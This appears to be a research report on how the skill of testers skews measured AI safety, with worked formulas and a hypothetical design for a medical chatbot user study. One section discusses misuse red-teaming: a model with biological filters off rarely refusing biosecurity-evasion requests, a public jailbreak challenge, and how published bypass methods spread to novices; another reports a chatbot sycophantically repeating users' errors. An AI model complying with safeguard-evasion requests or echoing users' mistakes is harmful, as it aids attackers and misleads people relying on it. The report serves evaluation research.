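Testers can easily miss failures like these if they assume every expert is an ideal user. For example, if a panel of doctors enters each case neutrally, the test won't show what happens when a doctor insists on the wrong diagnosis.

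### Misuse turns the argument around

Skill makes a safe outcome less likely when the user is trying to misuse the system. So if the first premise holds, expert red teaming will understate how well the system is protected against an average attacker.

In SecureBio's assessment, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. All the versions with the full set of safeguards had also refused every request. Results from the early version without filters would have greatly exaggerated what an ordinary customer could get, but they exposed a weakness that the filters had hidden.

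Public challenges show roughly how rare the most skilled attackers are. In February 2025, Anthropic invited people to get past an experimental set of filters and make a Claude model answer eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 participants, four (about 1.2%) succeeded on all eight. Most participants presumably volunteered because they thought they had a chance, so the share among ordinary users would be lower.

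The reply is that an average attacker is the wrong person to plan for. If H(u) is the harm done by a successful attempt at skill level u, and w(u) is now the share of attackers at that level, the expected harm per attempt is

Expected harm = Σ w(u) (1 − S(u)) H(u)

In a hypothetical example, 1% of attackers are experts, who succeed 20% of the time and do 100 units of harm per success. The other 99% succeed 1% of the time and do 1 unit per success. Almost 99% of all attempts fail, but the experts account for about 95% of the expected harm, which an average success rate would not show.

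Experts can also share what they find. If 10,000 people try to get past a safeguard and one in 1,000 can work out how, about ten will succeed. If one of them publishes the method and 30% of the others can copy it, about 3,000 more will get through. After publication, protection depends mostly on whether attackers can follow instructions rather than on whether they have the skill to find the method themselves.

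This reply is strong when the model's text is itself the harmful product, such as a fraudulent email, but weaker when the attacker still has to do something difficult. A shared method can get a novice an answer about biology, but not the laboratory skill that most participants in the Active Site trial lacked. Developers can also block a method once it becomes public, but not in model weights that people have already downloaded. For dangerous subjects, it therefore makes sense to report what the best attackers achieved and, separately, how much skill and time they needed.

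### What lay people and experts find

The argument so far depends on experts finding the same kinds of failures as other people, differing only in how many they find. The earlier comparisons on identical material give this some support, since physicians distinguished between chatbots' medical answers more clearly than laypeople did, and advanced programmers fixed more defects than beginners. Lay testers would be a poor substitute for experts in finding errors that take subject knowledge to recognise.

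Experts can disagree about what counts as a failure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review the free-form answers whose scoring was most contentious. The physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the original answer key for only six of 15 such answers. The original three physicians had agreed closely with one another, but they had worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled. Some of the failures in the original test may therefore reflect where one group of doctors drew the line between going to hospital now and seeing a doctor tomorrow.

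Contests open to the public bring in people with other kinds of knowledge. In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the program that cropped images on its site. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won by using his technical skill to generate artificial faces and show that the program favoured ones that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Roya Pakzad, who came third, used memes in two languages to show that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. A technically stronger tester who read only English might never have thought to try Arabic.

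At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people tried to make eight LLMs misbehave in a public red-teaming event. An event of this size can reveal problems that a small team would overlook. But attendees at a hacker conference aren't typical users, and their success counts can't be used to compare lay people with experts unless the organisers record each person's skill and give everyone the same tasks.

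Lay testers are most useful for finding failures that begin with the user, such as leaving out a symptom or misreading a warning. Experts can't easily make these mistakes on purpose because they know too much, and LLMs playing patients have the same problem.

### When the conclusion follows, fails or reverses

The table applies when the test otherwise resembles real use and testers differ from users in the consistent way described at the start.

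| Testers compared with users | Effect of skill on the safe outcome | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled | More likely, as with most advice | Too high |
| More skilled | None | Accurate |
| More skilled | Less likely, as with misuse | Too low |
| Less skilled | More likely | Too low |
| Same mix of skills | Any | Accurate |

The ChatGPT Health dispute adds another condition, because a test can also change how the model performs or how judges score it. Let T(u) be the result that the test gives for people at skill level u, and S(u) their true chance of a safe outcome in ordinary use. With t(u) and w(u) as the shares of testers and users at each level,

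Test result − Population safety = Σ t(u) [T(u) − S(u)] + Σ [t(u) − w(u)] S(u)

The first sum is the error from the test's format and scoring, and the second is the error from the testers' skill. In the hypothetical example from the start of the report, the true chances are 0.95 for experts and 0.70 for everyone else, and only 10% of users are experts. An expert-only test would then have a skill error of +0.225. If an awkward answer format lowered the experts' measured result to 0.65, the format error would be −0.30. The test result would be 0.65, below the population's true figure of 0.725, so the conclusion would be false even though all three premises were true.

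This is why the original ChatGPT Health result can't show whether tests run by experts overstate or understate protection. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the second sum makes their error rate too low, because patients give worse information than doctors do. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the first sum can be large and changes sign between models and cases. Nobody has measured both sums for the same product with real patients.

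Repeated testing can also widen the relative gap between experts and everyone else. Suppose a medical chatbot fails in 10 of every 100 consultations with a doctor and 30 of every 100 with a layperson, and its developer finds and fixes 8 of the doctor's 10 failures. If the same fixes remove 8 of the layperson's 30, the rates fall to 2 and 22 per 100. The chatbot is safer for both, but a layperson's risk has gone from three times the doctor's to eleven times, and a new test with doctors would show a failure rate of only 2%.

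## How to design a test that measures safety by user skill

A hypothetical health service is considering a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It wants to know how safe the chatbot would be for people with and without medical training. The results below are also hypothetical, but most parts of the study have been tried in real trials.

### Choosing the outcome

Each participant reads a case and decides what the patient should do. In one case, a man with failing kidneys wants a painkiller for his back. Before the study begins, pharmacists list the decisions that could harm each patient. They later score participants' decisions without knowing who made each one or whether that person had the chatbot. They don't score the chatbot's replies, because a warning doesn't protect a participant who doesn't understand it.

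A single measure can miss an effect. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave more than 1,000 students at Bocconi University access to ChatGPT, a lesson in causal reasoning, both or neither. This factorial design let the researchers measure the effect of each change and of the combination. ChatGPT raised marks on a business assignment by almost a full point out of five. The lesson did not change marks, but a separate text analysis showed that it widened the range of ideas. The health service should likewise record more than the decision, such as whether participants understood the warning and whether they would have asked a pharmacist.

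The test must include cases that the chatbot gets wrong. If the chatbot is always right, users who copy its answers look as safe as users who check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians without telling them that the model was wrong on some questions. Real users get no such warning either, but researchers should correct any false advice before participants go home.

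### Measuring the two skills

Participants then take a short test of subject knowledge and another of AI fluency. The knowledge test could include questions about what "contraindicated" means and which painkillers are risky for the kidneys. To test AI fluency, researchers could have participants plan a journey with a chatbot that lacks an important fact and makes one mistake, then note who supplies the fact and who catches the mistake.

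People's descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their skill, though a questionnaire is quicker than a test. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) found that French pupils' answers about AI and their own thinking didn't reliably predict how well they handled a chatbot. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), 300 adults asked chatbots about cancer screening. Among those who got no help with their prompts, people with more experience of LLMs obtained better information, but people who used LLMs more often for health questions obtained worse information. Grouping users by how often they use LLMs could therefore put some people in the wrong group.

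The study needs both tests because either skill could be the one that matters. For Anand and Idan's students, it was AI fluency. Both tests must also come before the main task, or a participant's success in the task could influence the rating of their skill. Even the practice mistake could make participants more wary, so the researchers should hold the tests several days earlier and not reveal the results.

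### Recruiting and assigning people

The trial by Cruces and colleagues in Argentina is a good model for recruitment. They defined two education groups in advance, recruited people for each, and randomly assigned AI access within each group. Participants could earn up to about $18 for good work, but competed only with people who had the same level of education and the same access to AI. This meant less educated participants had no reason to give up for fear of losing to graduates.

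Experts are harder to recruit, so researchers often ask each one for many decisions. The 46 physicians made 16 each, or 736 in total. But decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than 736 decisions by different people. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, then

Effective number of decisions = total decisions / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

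If we assume a correlation of 0.1, the 736 decisions would carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. The same problem arises when researchers assign whole classes, as they did at Bocconi, because students in one class may have a lot in common.

Finding people willing to work without AI is also becoming difficult. METR (2026) reports that more software developers declined to join its new productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made AI's benefit look too small. In a study of skill, fluent users might refuse more often than beginners, which would also distort the comparison between them.

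The health service could let the control group use whatever they normally use, including other chatbots. More people would probably take part, but the study would compare the new chatbot with people's current habits, not with using no AI. A study that compares the chatbot with no AI has to stop the control group from using AI. In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the control group's laptops and network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional AI use, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

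People who drop out should stay in the analysis where possible. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. Clerc and colleagues left out 27 pupils who attended their workshop but missed the test, and 19 who didn't finish all the exercises. If struggling pupils were more likely to be absent or stop early, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

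### What each comparison shows

Suppose that the health service gets these results on a set of difficult cases:

| Safe decisions | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Medical training | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot, so they can attribute each group's gain to it. But the gap between the groups may not be due to medical training, because nurses and doctors also differ from other people in education, income and age. Adjusting for these differences helps, but the researchers can't measure every way the groups differ.

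The chatbot helped untrained people more than trained people and halved the gap between them. But untrained people still made unsafe decisions in 40% of cases, compared with 30% for trained people.

The researchers also give the chatbot each complete case directly, and it makes a safe recommendation 90% of the time. Untrained users score 30 points lower than this, and trained users 20 points lower. To find out why, the researchers could load the complete case into the chatbot for a random half of its users, much as Cruces and colleagues gave their assistant the business report. If that half makes far more safe decisions than the other half, the other half had trouble describing the case. If it makes only slightly more, people probably have trouble understanding or accepting the chatbot's answer.

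### How many people the study needs

To compare two success rates p and q, a researcher needs roughly

People per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Using 7.85 in the formula gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For the two groups with the chatbot, at 60% and 70%, the formula gives about 350 people per group.

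Testing whether the chatbot narrowed the gap takes more people, because the result depends on four uncertain rates instead of two. The bracket now contains a term for each of the four groups, and the difference to detect is the 10 points between the two gains:

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24 + 0.25 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 714

The study therefore needs about 700 people in each of four groups, or 2,800 in total. If the true difference between the gains were only 5 points, it would need four times as many, more than 11,000.

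By contrast, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect the untrained group's 30-point gain, so a trial can easily be large enough to show that AI helps but far too small to show which group it helps more.

The same 2,800 people also allow a comparison by AI fluency if each fluency group contains about half of the trained and half of the untrained participants. Testing whether medical knowledge and fluency reinforce each other's effect on the gain would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size. Detecting rare harm also takes large samples, with about 2,300 people per group needed to detect a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2%.

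### Training, reminders and interface changes

Researchers can randomly assign a lesson, a reminder or a different screen to see whether it makes people safer, but they cannot randomly assign experience such as ten years of nursing.

Brief training can raise performance. *Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) gave 164 law students an exam with no AI, with access to an LLM, or with access and ten minutes of training. Access alone didn't help. Training raised the share of students who used the LLM from 26% to 41% and grades by 0.27 points. Because training also increased use, the higher grades don't show that students became better at using the LLM.

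Studies of learning have also found benefits from guidance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Students given an AI assistant and a structured way of prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later test without AI than students given only lecture slides. Students given the assistant but no guidance scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group. In a field experiment, Gallegos found that advice on using a course assistant as a tutor raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and the chance of passing by 12 percentage points.

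People can also change how they use AI without getting much better results. Pupils who attended a two-hour workshop run by Clerc and colleagues accepted 51.5% of badly specified prompts, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final scores were only modestly higher. Which classes attended depended on school timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start.

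In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then with GPT-4o. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice. Some participants then learned general prompting, while others learned to leave their assumptions out, ask for criticism and request evidence. The researchers found no gain in accuracy.

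The second kind of training made GPT-4o less likely to repeat a participant's mistake at the same place in the ranking. But it didn't reduce the share of mistakes that GPT-4o repeated somewhere in its advice, or make final rankings more accurate. The study was small. It also can't show how either kind of training compares with none, because everyone had watched a video about AI's tendency to agree with users.

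Rebitschek and colleagues tested a one-sentence reminder that a developer could add to any chatbot. It reminded users to ask about the options, their advantages and risks, and how likely each outcome is. Without it, the information people obtained earned only about 13% to 17% of the possible marks, depending on the scoring system. With it, the information improved moderately for all three chatbots but remained below the standard for informed decisions. The models were already old at the time of the study (one was GPT-3.5), and the researchers scored the chatbots' replies but didn't measure what people understood or did.

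The evidence is better for changes in behaviour and grades than for safety, because none of these trials measured whether people avoided harmful decisions. The health service could measure this by adding a third version of its test, in which the chatbot asks about kidney disease before recommending a painkiller. If untrained people then made safe decisions 70% of the time and trained people stayed at 70%, the change would have closed the gap between the two groups without further training.

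Combining several kinds of help makes it harder to tell what each one does. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, a registered trial due to end in December 2026, compares students given no AI, AI alone, AI with training, and AI with both training and incentives. It can show whether incentives help trained students, but not whether incentives would work without training.

### Transcripts, logs and privacy

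Transcripts show whether a participant left out the kidney disease or ignored a clear warning, but they can also contain private information. To protect their pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues didn't collect transcripts or details such as gender and ethnicity, so they couldn't test whether the workshop helped some groups more than others. The health service can avoid part of this problem because its patients are fictional. It should still tell participants not to mention their own health, remove names from the transcripts and store the skill scores under a code instead of a name.

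An LLM judge can score thousands of transcripts, but researchers need to check it first. Clerc and colleagues had people rate about 10% of the pupils' answers, and let GPT-4o score the rest only after it met a standard they had set in advance. Human ratings need checking too. In the trial of the reminder, raters agreed poorly on one scoring system (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44), so a third rater settled the disagreements.

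Logs from real use can show which questions people ask, how long they persist and when they give up. They rarely show what people do afterwards, and they don't directly measure skill. To estimate the share of users at each skill level, the health service could invite a random sample of its users to take the same two skill tests.

### Correcting simulated users with a small human sample

Simulated users could make a large study cheaper. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using LLMs in economic research, argues that they should amplify a human sample and not replace it. A method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, does this by measuring the simulator's error on cases where real results are also available:

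Corrected rate = simulated rate on the large set + (real rate − simulated rate) on the small set

Suppose simulated users without medical training make safe decisions in 80% of 2,000 cases. On another 200 cases, chosen at random from the same pool, simulated users make safe decisions 82% of the time and real people 65%. The simulation overestimates safety by 17 points on the 200 cases, so the corrected estimate for the 2,000 cases is 80 − 17 = 63%.

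The correction removes the bias, but may not make the estimate much more precise. If the simulated and real users had different outcomes in 46 of the 200 cases, the margin of error would be about 6.5 points, compared with 6.6 for the 200 people alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that gives the simulator a weight, λ:

Corrected rate = real rate on the small set + λ × (simulated rate on the large set − simulated rate on the small set)

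Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves the simulator out. In this example the best value is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 64% with a margin of 5.9 points. That is as precise as a trial with about 250 people.

In practice, the gains from adding simulated answers have been smaller. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a study in which adding 100,000 simulated answers about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave the same precision as 11,275 human answers. In an application to two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

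The method assumes that the human cases represent the larger set and that the simulator wasn't trained on them. To study skill, researchers also need a separate correction for each skill group, because a single average correction wouldn't recover a difference between groups that the simulator failed to reproduce. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an LLM's labels were 90% accurate, but the errors biased the analysis so much that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

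Even when several simulators agree, the test still needs real people. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six LLMs' answers with real survey answers from 12 countries and found that 58% of the variation in the models' errors was common to all six. Correcting each question with data from seven countries reduced the average error in the other five from 0.194 to 0.129. A correction can therefore carry over to new groups, but the study concerned opinions, and untrained patients may differ from nurses in ways that people from different countries do not differ from each other.

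Some researchers, including Zhou and colleagues in customer service, have already collected the matching human and simulated results that this correction needs. *PRISM-X* (2026) gave each simulated user the profile of a real participant, including their demographics and a description of their values. A safety study could also give each simulated user a real participant's skill scores.

### Reporting the results

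If 90% of the health service's users have no medical training, its report could begin with this table, based on 700 people in each group:

| With the chatbot | Safe decisions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training | 70% | 67% to 73% |
| No medical training (worst group) | 60% | 56% to 64% |
| Weighted to actual users | 61% | 58% to 64% |

The gap is 10 points, with a confidence interval from 5 to 15. The interval for the weighted figure doesn't account for uncertainty about the share of untrained users, so the report should show that figure for other plausible shares.

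Researchers should define the groups in advance and pick the worst one from that list. If they divide participants into ten groups of 50 and every group's true rate is 70%, the lowest observed rate will be about 60% on average, just by chance. They can check a surprisingly bad result by testing new participants from that group. In a misuse test, experts may be the worst group.

A table of single decisions also doesn't measure the safety of regular use. Some participants should therefore use the chatbot for several cases, so that the health service can report how many people at each skill level made no unsafe decisions in one, five and ten uses. It can't calculate the figures for five and ten uses from the single-use rate, because one person may keep making the same mistake.

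### Cost, speed and demands for human testing

An online study can be fairly cheap. If the health service paid average bonuses of about $9, as in Argentina, a study of 2,800 people would cost around $25,000 before recruitment fees, experts' higher pay and the pharmacists' time. Laboratory trials cost far more. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) points out that tests with live users can also expose them to systems that nobody has validated. Fictional cases reduce this risk but leave out some of the pressure of real illness.

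New models arrive faster than most trials can finish. Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment between September and November 2025, and their paper is dated May 2026. The health service could save time by keeping its cases, skill tests and scoring rules ready and a panel of volunteers available. It could then rerun the simulated users within days of a new model's release and test a few hundred people soon afterwards. It would have to estimate the correction again each time, because people may respond to the new model differently from the simulated users.

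Evaluators increasingly recommend tests with people, though developers can ignore these recommendations. Hong and colleagues want physical laboratory trials to check assessments of biological risk, and Zhou and colleagues want developers to check simulated users against real ones. The trial guidelines described at the start of the report also recommend measuring both kinds of skill.

Medical-device regulation offers a precedent for testing each kind of user separately. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance advises manufacturers to test a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Testing 15 people can reveal common problems, but there is a 46% chance that none of them will run into a problem that affects one user in 20.
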